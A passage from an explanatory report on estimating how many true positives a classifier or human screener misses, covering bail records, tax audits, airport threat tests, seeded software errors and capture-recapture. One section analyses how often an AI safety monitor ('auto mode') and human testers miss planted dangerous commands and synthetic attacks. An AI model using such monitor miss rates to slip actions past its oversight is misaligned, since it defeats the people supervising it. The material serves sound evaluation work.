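|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 7% |
| 6.25% (half the checked rate) | 28 | 29% |
| 12.5% (the same) | 50 | 43% |
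| 25% (twice) | 95 | 59% |
| 100% | 365 | 85% |

If a doctor is confident that the cancer rate among unchecked patients is between half and twice the rate among checked patients, the miss rate is between 29% and 59%, before allowing for chance in the small sample. For the scan to miss no more than a quarter of cancers, the rate among unchecked patients would have to be below 4.8%, about 38% of the rate among checked patients. Anyone who claims the scan is that good has to explain why doctors would have chosen such high-risk patients to check.

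Rambachan and colleagues use the term "breakdown level" for the point at which a conclusion fails. They applied the idea to personal loans at a large Australian bank. When they ignored unrecorded differences between funded and unfunded applicants, a credit score appeared more accurate for people with higher incomes. They then calculated how large those differences would have to be for the gap in accuracy to disappear. Applicants can also turn down a loan offer, so the bank's or the applicant's private reasons could matter.

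### Judges who differ in leniency

Unrecorded reasons are a central problem in bail research. A judge sees a defendant's behaviour in court and hears the lawyers, while the researcher has only a database. Bail has the same form as the running example if we treat a defendant who would return for trial as a positive and a decision to release as a flag. A missed case is then a defendant who stays in jail but would have returned.

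*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections often fail on such data even when the database contains everything the judges knew. One likely reason is that if judges detain every defendant of a certain kind, none of them gets a label. Chen and colleagues describe a proposed remedy that fills in a negative label wherever decision-makers consistently reject a case. That may help train a classifier, but it can't be used to measure how often judges wrongly detain people, because it assumes they are right whenever they agree.

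The records contain more information where judges disagree. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses this to compare an algorithm with human judges, through a method called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, and 15 of those 80 failed to return. A strict judge released 60 of every 100, and 9 of those 60 failed to return. Defendants are assigned to judges at random, so both judges see similar people.

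The researcher starts from the lenient judge's 80 released defendants, all of whom have labels. The algorithm ranks them by risk and "detains" the riskiest 20, leaving 60, as many as the strict judge released. If only 6 of those 60 failed to return, the algorithm did better than the strict judge at the same release rate.

Contraction doesn't require guessing what a detained defendant would have done. But the 60 defendants passed both the lenient judge and the algorithm, so the result doesn't show how the algorithm would perform alone. Chen and colleagues report that two related studies, one by Lakkaraju and colleagues and one by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), found that algorithms could outperform some judges on bail records.

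The same records put limits on the strict judge's miss rate. Of every 100 defendants, the lenient judge released 80, of whom 65 returned and 15 didn't. The other 20 have no label, so between 65 and 85 of every 100 would return if released. The strict judge released 51 who returned, and therefore missed between 14 and 34. That puts the miss rate between 22% (14 / 65) and 40% (34 / 85). The strict judge's records alone would give a range of 0% to 44%.

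To get a single figure, the researcher needs a stronger assumption. With two judges, the formula that Chen and colleagues analyse divides the difference in returning defendants by the difference in released defendants. Here that gives (65 − 51) / (80 − 60), or 70%. If 70% of all defendants would return, the strict judge missed 19 of 70, or 27%.

The 70% estimate treats the extra 20 defendants the lenient judge released as typical of everyone. Suppose the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, plus those 20. Fourteen of the 20 returned, compared with 51 of the first 60, so they were riskier than those both judges released. They may also have been safer than the 20 both judges detained. For the overall figure to be 70%, exactly 5 of those last 20 would have to return, and nothing in the records shows that they would.

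More generally, the formula is exact only if the unrecorded features that make a defendant's release depend on the judge are uncorrelated with the defendant's true risk. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for most purposes and derive bounds that don't require it. The bounds still assume that the assignment of judges is unrelated to unrecorded risk and that the judge affects the label only by deciding whether to release the defendant.

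Comparing two decision-makers' errors is easier than measuring either one's. In the example, the strict judge released 14 fewer defendants who returned. Since both judges saw similar people, the strict judge must have wrongly detained 14 more of every 100, whatever the total number who would return. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) explains a general version of this result by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who show that a randomised trial of human decisions made with and without AI advice can identify the difference in classification errors between the two, but not the hidden errors themselves.

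An algorithm that has never made real decisions is harder to assess. D'Amour came across this problem while consulting for a company that wanted to automate small loans. The records showed what happened when an officer approved a loan that the software would have refused, but they had no outcome for loans that an officer refused and the software would have approved. The width of the bounds is proportional to the share of all cases in this second group.

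Comparing two human decision-makers can narrow this gap. Suppose an algorithm would release 70 of every 100 defendants. For every 70 such defendants, one judge's records show 50 who returned, 5 who failed to and 15 with no label, so between 50 and 65 would return. A more lenient judge's records show 45 who returned, 15 who failed to and 10 with no label, which gives 45 to 55. If cases were assigned to judges at random, both ranges apply, so between 50 and 55 would return. D'Amour points out that this gives a tighter range than using only the most lenient judge, as contraction does.

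### Tax examiners who miss evasion

Economists have also used differences between people to estimate how much the checks themselves miss. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) avoids selective checking by auditing a random sample of tax returns. But an examiner can miss undeclared income and record the taxpayer as honest.

Feinstein (1990), in *Detection Controlled Estimation*, gave a name to the approach that the IRS later adopted. It models two things together: how likely a taxpayer is to evade, given features such as income and type of business, and how likely an examiner is to notice. The data show only evasion that both happened and came to light. If the two are independent,

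share of returns with detected evasion = share with evasion × share of evasion detected.

Comparing examiners shows how much evasion each detects relative to the others, but not what fraction of all evasion any of them detects. Suppose two examiners receive similar returns, and one finds evasion in 30% of them while the other finds it in 15%. The second evidently detects half as much as the first. But the first might detect all of it, in which case 30% of taxpayers evade, or only half, in which case 60% do.

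Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, applied a refined model, in which an examiner may find only part of the evasion on a return, to audits from 1982 and 1985. The model includes a separate detection rate for each examiner with at least 15 cases, and there were 43 such examiners in each year. The average examiner detected about half of all evasion. Each dollar of evasion that examiners found therefore implied a total of about $1.95 in evasion, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly $1.60 to $2.40.

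Feinstein warns that overall detection rates are much harder to establish than differences between examiners. In one version of the model, the overall evasion rate and the overall detection rate appear only as a product, so no amount of data can separate them. Other versions can estimate the two rates separately, but the estimates depend on the assumed mathematical form. In effect, the model identifies a group of best examiners and measures everyone else against them. The best examiners' estimated detection rates ranged from about 75% to over 90%, depending on the version. Feinstein suggests giving a set of reference cases to examiners already known to be outstanding, to provide an independent standard.

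The model estimated a slightly lower detection rate for exaggerated deductions than for hidden income. This is a reason to doubt the model, because exaggerated deductions leave a paper trail and should be easier to detect. On the other hand, its estimate of total evasion by individual filers in 1982 was $47.0 billion, close to the $46.2 billion that the IRS had obtained by a different method.

The earlier method came from a 1976 audit study in which examiners worked without the forms that employers and banks use to report payments, according to the IRS's *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016*. When the IRS later compared the forms with the audit results, it found that examiners had missed $2.28 of the unreported income shown on the forms for every dollar they had detected. For years afterwards, it multiplied income detected without such forms by 3.28. Its first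 estimates with Feinstein's approach, for 2001, used multipliers between 2.0 and 4.2, depending on the kind of income and taxpayer.

These adjustments have large effects. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Tax Gap* (2024) that the adjustment raised estimated underreporting by individuals for 2014–2016 from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. Nearly half of the total is underreporting that no examiner found. GAO criticised the IRS for not analysing the causes of this undetected part. By July 2025 the IRS was working with outside researchers on a new method. The Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* reports that the agency delayed its fall 2025 update and that its chief executive told Congress about a deep review of the data and methods.

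### Waiting for the outcome

When nobody can check an unflagged case now, a later event may reveal its true class. Rambachan and colleagues mention default on other credit products as a substitute for default on a loan the bank never made. They use such proxies to bound the missing rate instead of treating them as true labels. In medicine, the usual substitute is follow-up of patients who tested negative.

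Cancer screening programmes look for missed cases by tracking cancers diagnosed between one screening and the next. Suppose a programme finds 60 cancers, and another 20 are diagnosed within a year among people who tested negative. Treating all 20 as misses gives a miss rate of 20 / 80, or 25%. But if 8 of them started growing only after the screening, there were 12 real misses and the rate is 17%. If the screening also missed 10 slow-growing cancers that caused no symptoms that year, there were 22 misses and the rate is 27%. Waiting longer would reveal more of the slow-growing cancers, but would also include more cancers that started after the screening.

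Pavlou and colleagues describe studies of MRI scans for early multiple sclerosis in which average follow-up ranged from 7 months to 14 years. The shorter studies tended to overstate sensitivity and understate specificity. This would happen if some patients developed clear symptoms only later. In a short study, such a patient counts as healthy, so a scan that missed the disease is scored as a correct negative, and a scan that caught it is scored as a false alarm.

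Many studies give the definitive test to patients who test positive and follow up the rest. Pavlou and colleagues call the resulting error differential verification bias, and note that it can make both sensitivity and specificity look too high if the second method is worse at finding disease. The PIOPED study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, used such a design. Patients who hadn't had the definitive X-ray of those arteries were followed for a year. A clot that dissolved without causing further trouble would count as no clot. That may be acceptable to a doctor who wants to know which patients need treatment, but it gives a lower miss rate than counting every clot would.

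## Testing with planted positives

Follow-up works only for missed cases that eventually come to light, and some never do. An operator can instead create positives, insert them into the stream of cases, and divide the number the classifier misses by the number inserted. A bank could send fraudulent-looking payments from test accounts, and a call centre can stage calls that a person answers.

Jain and colleagues describe the same calculation for known positives, but here the operator makes the positives instead of finding them. Suppose an operator plants 300 positives and the classifier misses 33. The planted miss rate is 11%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 15%, and no one has had to label a natural case. If the operator plants only 30 and the classifier catches them all, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 10% on the planted miss rate. In the running example, a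 random audit needed about 54,000 clean checks to show the same bound for natural positives.

However, the result describes the planted cases, and it applies to natural ones only if the two are equally hard to catch.

### How much natural cases can differ

An operator can quantify this assumption by first sorting positives into types, such as kinds of fraud, so that the classifier misses planted and natural cases of the same type equally often. Each type's share of natural positives is then divided by its share of planted positives, and Γ (gamma) is the largest of these ratios. If a type makes up 30% of natural fraud but 10% of planted fraud, Γ is at least 3.

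The natural miss rate can't be more than Γ times the planted one. To see why, let *a*ₖ be type *k*'s share of natural positives, *b*ₖ its share of planted positives and *m*ₖ its miss rate. Since *a*ₖ ≤ Γ*b*ₖ for every type,

natural miss rate = Σ *a*ₖ*m*ₖ ≤ Γ × Σ *b*ₖ*m*ₖ = Γ × planted miss rate.

With a planted miss rate of 11% and a Γ of 3, the natural miss rate is at most 33%. It reaches 33% if the classifier misses every case of certain types and catches everything else, and those types make up 11% of planted positives but 33% of natural ones. In the running example, where the classifier caught 500 positives, this would mean about 246 missed cases, compared with about 62 at a miss rate of 11%. Allowing for chance in the sample of 300 raises the limit to about 45%.

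A larger Γ also requires more planted positives. To show that the natural miss rate is 10% or less, the operator must plant about 30 positives if Γ is 1, 90 if it is 3, and 3,000 if it is 100, and the classifier must catch them all. Even the largest of these numbers is far below 54,000, but few classifiers would catch all 3,000.

If the operator never planted some type that occurs naturally, Γ is infinite and there is no bound. For example, ten thousand planted card payments provide no evidence about how often the classifier misses fraudulent loan applications. If the operator can justify an upper limit on the share of natural positives that belong to unplanted types, they can add that limit to the bound for the planted types. A limit of 5% would raise the 33% bound to 38%.

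Choosing the mix of planted cases is difficult because the natural mix includes the misses. It is tempting to copy the mix of confirmed positives, but this favours the types that the classifier already catches. Suppose the running example has 500 missed cases and two equally common types of positive:

| | Type A | Type B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural positives | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Natural positives caught | 450 | 50 | 500 |
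| Planted in the same mix as those caught | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Planted positives missed | 9 | 9 | 18 |

The classifier misses 18% of the planted cases but 50% of the natural ones. Type B is five times as common among natural cases as among planted ones, so the upper bound on the natural miss rate is five times 18%, or 90%.

The operator can do better by calculating a separate rate for each type. The classifier caught 90% of planted type A cases and 10% of planted type B cases, which implies 450 / 0.9 = 500 natural positives of type A and 50 / 0.1 = 500 of type B. The operator gets the true total without knowing the mix in advance. However, the type B estimate is unreliable because only ten type B cases were planted. If the classifier had caught two of them instead of one, the estimate would have been 250. The operator should therefore plant more of the types that the classifier rarely catches.

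All of this assumes that planted and natural cases of the same type are equally hard to catch. Defining types more narrowly makes that more plausible, but it also tends to increase Γ, because the operator is more likely to have planted few or no cases of some type.

### Errors seeded in software

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report by the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, credits H. D. Mills with the idea of planting errors in programs. Mills adapted a method that biologists use to count animals. Someone plants known errors in a program, and a debugger searches for errors without knowing which ones were planted. The share of planted errors found is an estimate of the share of original errors found.

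Suppose a program has 80 original errors and 20 seeded ones, and the debugger finds 25 errors, of which 6 are seeded. The debugger has found 30% of the seeded errors, so the 19 original errors it found should be about 30% of all the original errors, which gives an estimate of 63. If 5 of the 25 had been seeded, the estimate would have been 80, and if 4 had been, 105.

Larger numbers help, but the estimate can still be imprecise. In an example by McConnell (1997), testers find 31 of 50 seeded defects and 600 original ones, which implies about 967 original defects in total. The 95% confidence interval for the share found is about 48% to 74%, so the total could be from about 810 to 1,250.

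The 1977 report's simplest model treats all errors as equally easy to find. It concedes that this may be wrong, since any debugger seems to find some errors quickly while others consistently resist discovery. It therefore also considers seeding in proportion to the natural mix. The following figures come from its example:

| Difficulty | Original errors | Seeded errors | Share the debugger finds |
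|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,140 | 60 | 40% |
| Medium | 570 | 30 | 17% |
| Hard | 190 | 10 | 0% |

The debugger finds 551 of the 1,900 original errors and 29 of the 100 seeded ones, so the estimate is 551 / 0.29, or 1,900. Γ is 1 here because the seeded errors have the same mix of difficulty as the original ones. If all 100 seeded errors had been easy, the debugger would have found 40 of them and the estimate would have been only about 1,380.

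To match the mix of original errors, engineers have to know what share of them is hard before anyone has found a hard one. The report also describes estimating each category separately, which doesn't require knowing the mix. But the debugger in this example finds no hard errors, seeded or original, so the number of original hard errors remains unknown. McConnell recommends seeding errors across all of a program's functions and all levels of severity, which at least reduces the risk of leaving out a type.

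### Threat images in airport X-rays

Airports use planted positives to test human screeners. In threat image projection, the X-ray system adds a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the system had projected one. If it had, the screener inspects the bag again without the projection. Schwaninger and Wales note that the basic principle predates airport screening, and cite Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspection.

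Real bombs are so rare that a random search of bags that screeners had passed would almost certainly find none. Planting fake bombs is therefore one of the few ways to measure how many real ones screeners would miss.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They found that about 100 images per screener gave a reasonably consistent measure of that person's performance, as long as the images were hard enough that screeners caught fewer than 90% of them on average.

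It was less clear whether catching projected threats had much to do with catching real ones. The system picks the item and its position at random, so a gun may appear to pass through the heel of a shoe. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from their own airport. They judged that 34% had visible artefacts or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected onto bags. Screeners at that airport caught 88% of projected threats, and some of those may have been easier to spot than a deliberately hidden threat.

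Buser and colleagues compared the projection scores of 474 screeners with the results of almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more projected items also tended to catch more real ones. This is good evidence that the scores can identify weaker screeners, but it doesn't show that the miss rates for projected and real items are equal. If every screener missed real items three times as often as projected ones, both miss rates would still rank the screeners in the same order.

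The mix of images matters too. Guns made up about 15% of the image library for one type of machine in the study. If all real threats were guns, Γ would be almost 7, and the miss rate on real threats could be as high as about 80% even if the rate on projected images were 12%. An airport can avoid this by reporting the miss rate for guns separately.

Planting can also change the performance it measures, because people are more likely to overlook things they rarely see. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the system aimed to project threats onto 2.9% of bags. This makes apparent threats far more common and may keep screeners alert, which is one reason airports use it, but the scores then measure how well screeners perform when they see threats often. Software that classifies each case separately doesn't have this problem.

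### Covert checkpoint tests

Covert tests avoid unrealistic images and test the entire checkpoint, including scanners and hand searches. The best-known results are from the United States. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015), an ABC News article, reported that Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners had failed 67 of 70 recent tests by the Department of Homeland Security. One tester set off an alarm, but the screener who then patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back.

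Screeners missed 96% of planted threats, but they might miss a different share of real ones. The Γ argument also applies to catches, so the catch rate on real threats is at most Γ times the rate on planted ones, which was 4.3% (3 of 70). If Γ is 3, screeners would catch at most 13% of real threats, and if Γ is 10, at most 43%. An unrepresentative mix of planted threats therefore can't explain the result unless the mix was extreme.

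Roth (2015), the department's Inspector General, told Congress in *TSA: Security Gaps* that auditors "without any special knowledge or training" had carried out the latest tests. This is evidence against attributing the result to unusually skilled testers, who would make every type of threat harder to catch. Two years earlier, John Pistole, then the TSA's administrator, had called such testers "super terrorists" who knew exactly what the agency's procedures were. The auditors tested eight airports of different sizes and found consistent results at all of them. The official figures are classified, so the count of 67 out of 70 comes from officials who spoke to ABC News.

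Newer figures are even less precise. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, asked a source whether screeners had failed 80% of the next round of tests, and the source told the reporters they were "in the ballpark". According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the Inspector General issued a report in November 2025 on another round and raised serious concerns about screening. The department restricted one key finding to 13 people, and no failure rate is public.

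Covert tests can also be too easy. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) describes a TSA programme of roughly 6,500 tests a year that used local role players. The TSA told GAO that the programme's pass rates were unreliable. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compares tests that airport staff and headquarters staff ran using the same scenarios. For threats carried through checkpoints, airport staff consistently recorded higher detection rates, and the gap exceeded the TSA's limit. One screener said that colleagues often recognised a test because airport officials used the same bag every time. At another airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests.

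GAO also found that the tests didn't match the threats the TSA was concerned about. The TSA's risk assessment included 20 attack scenarios involving the faster lanes for pre-approved passengers, but only one of the 30 test scenarios used those lanes. If testers ran all 30 equally often and a fifth of real attackers chose those lanes, Γ would be at least 6.

### A dangerous command in every session

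Anthropic used the same method to compare auto mode with the human approvals it replaces. For a study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it caused no harm because only the displayed text was different. Anthropic also ran auto mode on the same commands.

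| | Caught | Missed | Miss rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 (13.6%) | 910 | 86.4% | 84% to 88% |
| Auto mode | 937 (89%) | 116 | 11.0% | 9% to 13% |

The intervals are narrow because every session contained a positive. They are calculated as if the 1,053 commands were independent, so if many were near-copies, the interval for auto mode should be wider.

People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change with session length. The 13.6% average for people therefore depends on when the dangerous commands appeared. If dangerous commands in everyday use tend to come late in long sessions, people would catch less than 13.6% of them.

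The testers may also have behaved differently from ordinary users. They weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose from a bad command, which could have made them careless. But knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful. The study doesn't show which effect was larger.

The bigger question for auto mode is whether natural dangerous actions are as easy to recognise as these "clearly dangerous" commands. If natural actions of each type are as recognisable as the planted ones and Γ is 3, auto mode would miss at most 33% of natural dangerous actions. It would therefore catch at least 67%, while people would catch at most 41%. Auto mode would still catch more than people for any Γ up to about 4, so the comparison is more robust than the 11% figure. If natural actions are more subtle than the planted ones, even the 33% limit may be too low, and Anthropic's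 tests on real dangerous actions are more relevant.

### Reusing planted cases

Planted tests are easy to repeat, unlike natural incidents. An operator can run two versions of a classifier on the same cases and see which one misses fewer, without worrying that one version received harder cases. The operator can also run a small set every day to quickly detect whether an update has broken something. An audit that finds one or two misses a month couldn't detect the problem that quickly.

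However, planted cases gradually become less informative with repeated use. As with an audit sample, engineers who use the cases to improve a classifier need fresh ones to evaluate the new version. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least 10% of its projected images every year. A software team can hide some planted cases from the engineers and use them only to test the finished version.

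It is also easier to measure improvement on planted cases than to estimate the miss rate on real traffic. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks before and after Anthropic strengthened it, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses and they were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

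## Using a second detector to estimate misses

Planted positives may be easier or harder to catch than natural ones. A second detector avoids this problem because it can find natural positives that the classifier missed. The operator runs the classifier and the second detector on the same cases, has reviewers check every case that either one flags, and uses the overlap between the two sets of confirmed positives to estimate how many positives both missed.

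Statisticians call this capture-recapture, after the way biologists count animals. A biologist catches some fish in a lake, tags them, puts them back, and later nets a second batch. If 20% of the second batch have tags, the first catch was probably about 20% of all the fish in the lake. The National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling* notes that the method works only under simplifying assumptions about how well the tagged animals represent the rest.

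### The Lincoln–Petersen formula

Suppose a second detector runs on the million cases in the running example, and reviewers confirm 300 of its flags as positive. The classifier had caught 200 of these and missed 100.

| | Second detector caught | Second detector missed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier caught | *a* = 200 | *b* = 300 |
| Classifier missed | *c* = 100 | *d* = unknown |

If the detectors are independent, the classifier catches the same share of the positives that the second detector caught as of those it missed:

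*a* / (*a* + *c*) = *b* / (*b* + *d*), so *d* = *bc* / *a*.

Adding up the four groups gives the Lincoln–Petersen formula:

total positives = (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*) / *a*.

Here about 300 × 100 / 200 = 150 positives were missed by both detectors, so the total is about 750. The classifier missed about 250 of these, or 33%. The shorter calculation *c* / (*a* + *c*) = 100 / 300 gives the same answer. Jain and colleagues apply this calculation to known positives; here it treats the second detector's finds as a random sample of all positives.

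Chapman's small-sample version of the formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 703 to 795 for the total, which puts the miss rate between 29% and 37%. Reviewers need to check only flagged cases to get this result. A random audit of 3,000 unflagged cases that found no positives would still be consistent with a miss rate of 67%. But the interval accounts only for random variation, and would be just as narrow if the detectors weren't independent.

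*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies capture-recapture to deaths in Gaza, lists four assumptions behind the two-list method:

- The population stays the same between the two captures.
- Every member has the same chance of capture, and that chance isn't close to zero.
- The captures are independent.
- Nobody makes mistakes when matching one list to the other.

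An operator can easily meet the first and last of these by running both detectors on the same numbered cases. But many systems send the second detector only the cases the first let pass. The overlap is then zero by design, and the formula divides by zero.

The method also requires removing false alarms first. *A Capture-Recapture Approach for Estimation of Detection Probabilities in Aerial Surveys* (Maxim, Harrington and Kennedy, 1981) proposed it for surveys with no ground truth, provided that the observers report no false positives. With a classifier, reviewers can meet this condition by checking every flag. It is much harder to ensure equal chances of detection and independence between the detectors.

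### Missed intrusions in network traffic

Mane, Srivastava and colleagues brought the method to machine learning in *Estimation of False Negatives in Classification* (2004). Their follow-up, *Estimating missed actual positives using independent classifiers* (2005), describes routers that handle 300,000 to 500,000 connections a minute, too many for anyone to label. The group treated two or more classifiers as the captures and used their overlap to estimate the number of missed positives. They discussed the problem in detecting network intrusions and identifying business opportunities.

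The 2005 paper concentrates on the formula's requirement that the two classifiers be independent among actual intrusions, meaning that knowing one caught an intrusion doesn't change the odds that the other did. Two good classifiers can meet this requirement even though they agree most of the time. According to the paper, the requirement is met if each classifier uses only its own set of features and the two sets are independent among intrusions.

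Finding such sets takes a lot of computation, so the paper proposes a shortcut that looks for sets with less dependence. The paper reports promising first results on synthetic data. The shortcut may work less well on real intrusions, because an attacker who hides one sign of an attack will probably hide others too.

### Two tests with known answers

An operator who plants positives knows how many both detectors missed and can check the formula against that number. The August 2026 tester study allows such a check, because 1,053 people and auto mode each judged the same dangerous commands. Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that people approved, and people blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. These counts and the published totals imply that both caught 137 and both missed 110. Anthropic published the counts, but the capture-recapture calculation is this report's own.

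A money-laundering dataset provides another check. *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) compares a conventional model built from decision trees with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model. The data are synthetic, so the researchers knew which 1,251 transactions in the test set were illicit.

| Detectors | Both caught | Only the first caught | Only the second caught | Both missed (estimate) | Both missed (true) |
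|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, people | 137 | 800 | 6 | 35 | 110 |
| Language model, decision trees | 652 | 410 | 59 | 37 | 130 |

In both cases, the formula's estimate of the positives that both detectors missed is only about a third of the true number. Auto mode missed 6 of the 143 commands that people caught, or 4.2%, but its real miss rate was 11.0%. The 95% confidence interval for the 4.2% is about 2% to 9%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If people and auto mode had been independent, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, instead of 6.

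The estimate for the weaker detector is much better. Of the commands that auto mode caught, people missed 85.4%, close to their actual miss rate of 86.4%. In the money-laundering data, the estimated miss rate is 39% for the decision trees (actual 43%) and 8% for the language model (actual 15%). A strong detector finds most of what a weak one misses, so little is left to estimate. An operator who checks a good classifier with a weaker second detector gets a less accurate estimate, because many of the classifier's misses go unfound.

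The language model wouldn't be a practical second detector anyway. It also flagged 87% of the harmless transactions in the sample, so reviewers would have to check most of the million transactions in the full test set. Its prompts didn't mark which transaction to judge, which may explain some of these errors.

### Hard cases and the direction of the error

The estimates are too low because positives that are hard for one detector tend to be hard for the other. Let *p* be the chance that the classifier catches a particular positive and *q* the chance that the second detector does. Even if the detectors decide separately on each case, the expected share of positives that both catch is

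average of *pq* = (average *p*) × (average *q*) + covariance of *p* and *q*.

The formula assumes the covariance is zero. If *p* and *q* tend to be high for the same positives, the covariance is positive, the overlap is larger than independence predicts, and the estimated total is too small.

Suppose there are 1,000 positives, half easy and half hard, and each detector catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each catches 500 positives, with 410 in common. The formula estimates a total of 500 × 500 / 410, or about 610, which implies a miss rate of 18% when the true rate is 50%. The estimate is too low because the second detector finds mostly easy cases, which the classifier also tends to catch. Planting positives that the classifier already catches leads to the same error.

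Variation in difficulty doesn't bias the estimate if it affects only one detector. Fatigue in the tester study, for example, affected only people, so it didn't contribute to the covariance. The covariance more likely arose because some commands looked less dangerous than others to both people and auto mode.

Negative dependence has the opposite effect. Suppose the classifier catches 80% of stolen-card payments and 20% of payments from fake accounts, while the second detector does the reverse. With 500 payments of each type, the two detectors have only 160 catches in common, and the formula gives a total of about 1,560 instead of the true 1,000.

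*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* gives a Norwegian example of positive dependence. When the police and the labour inspectorate learn of a death at work, the doctor who examines the body is probably told too, and records it as work-related. A death that appears in one register is therefore more likely to appear in the others, so capture-recapture underestimates the number missing from all of them.

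If the operator is confident that any dependence is positive, they can still use the estimate as a lower bound on misses. In the running example, the second detector found 100 misses, so the miss rate is at least 100 / 600, or 17%. Ruling out negative dependence raises this lower bound to 33%, apart from sampling error. Like user reports, the method can then show that a classifier is bad but not that it is good.

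Accounting for recorded features can remove some of the dependence. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) assumes only that two lists are independent among cases with the same recorded features. If the database showed which positives were easy and which were hard, the operator could apply the formula to each group. The estimates would be 450 × 450 / 405 = 500 for the easy group and 50 × 50 / 5 = 500 for the hard group, both correct. But the estimate for the hard group depends on just five shared finds, and if there had been three by chance, it would have been 833. The database also has to record whatever makes a case hard.

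### What a third detector adds

With two detectors, the data can't show whether they are independent, because *d* is unknown and any value of it fits the other three counts. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that checking a set of sources for dependence always requires at least one source outside the set, and recommends using three or more sources. Only one of the studies it reviewed used three.

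A third detector lets the operator see how the other two are related among the positives it caught. The usual assumption is that they are related in the same way among the positives it missed. Write *n*₁₁₀ for the number of positives that the first two detectors caught and the third missed, and so on for the other groups. The assumption gives

*n*₀₀₀ = (*n*₁₁₁ × *n*₁₀₀ × *n*₀₁₀ × *n*₀₀₁) / (*n*₁₁₀ × *n*₁₀₁ × *n*₀₁₁).

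This allows any two detectors to be dependent, but it still extends a pattern from positives that someone caught to positives that nobody did. Suppose again that there are 500 easy and 500 hard positives, and that each of three detectors catches 90% of the easy ones. The result depends heavily on how many hard ones they catch:

| Share of hard positives each detector catches | Missed by all three (estimate) | Missed by all three (true) |
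|---|---|---|
| 10% | 365 | 365 |
| 5% | 100 | 429 |
| 1% | 5 | 486 |
| 0% | fewer than 1 | about 500 |

The result in the first row is perfect only because the numbers happen to be symmetrical. In the last row, all three detectors miss the same half of the positives, so the records are identical to what they would be if those positives didn't exist.

Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) argue in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that every capture-recapture estimate relies on an assumption connecting observed cases to unobserved ones. Two models can fit the observed data equally well and give totals that differ by any amount. Adding detectors reduces the number of cases that all of them miss, but no data can test the assumption about those cases.

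Their example is the number of civilians killed in the Kosovo war between March and June 1999. Four lists, three from interviews with refugees and one from exhumations, together named 4,400 people. The original analysis used the four-list version of the assumption above, which gives an estimate of 16,941 deaths. Assuming instead that two of the interview projects were independent gives 9,691. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer the lower figure because they can defend its assumption. The two projects covered similar areas, and neither deliberately sought or avoided people whom the other had interviewed. They say researchers who can't defend any assumption for their data shouldn't publish an estimate.

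They also show how to vary the independence assumption. For two detectors, let ξ (xi) be the classifier's odds of catching a positive that the second detector missed, divided by its odds of catching one that the second detector caught. Then *d* = *bc* / (ξ*a*), and ξ is 1 if the detectors are independent. For Kosovo, they tried values of ξ as low as 0.7, which raised the estimate from 9,691 to 12,942.

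The true values in the two tests above were much lower, at 0.32 for the tester study and 0.29 for the money-laundering data. If an analyst of the tester study had considered values only down to 0.7, their upper bound on auto mode's miss rate would have been 5.6%, about half the real rate.

### Estimating errors without reviewers

Capture-recapture needs reviewers to confirm the flags. Latent class models are meant to work without this review, by treating each case's true class as a hidden variable and estimating the error rates that best explain the detectors' outputs.

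Two detectors sort cases into four groups. The shares of these groups add up to 100%, so they provide only three independent figures. But there are five unknowns: the prevalence, and a miss rate and a false alarm rate for each detector. In 1980, the statisticians Hui and Walter showed how to get enough information by applying two detectors to two populations with different prevalence. If each detector's error rates are the same in both populations, there are six figures and six unknowns. Three detectors on a single population also work, with seven figures and seven unknowns.

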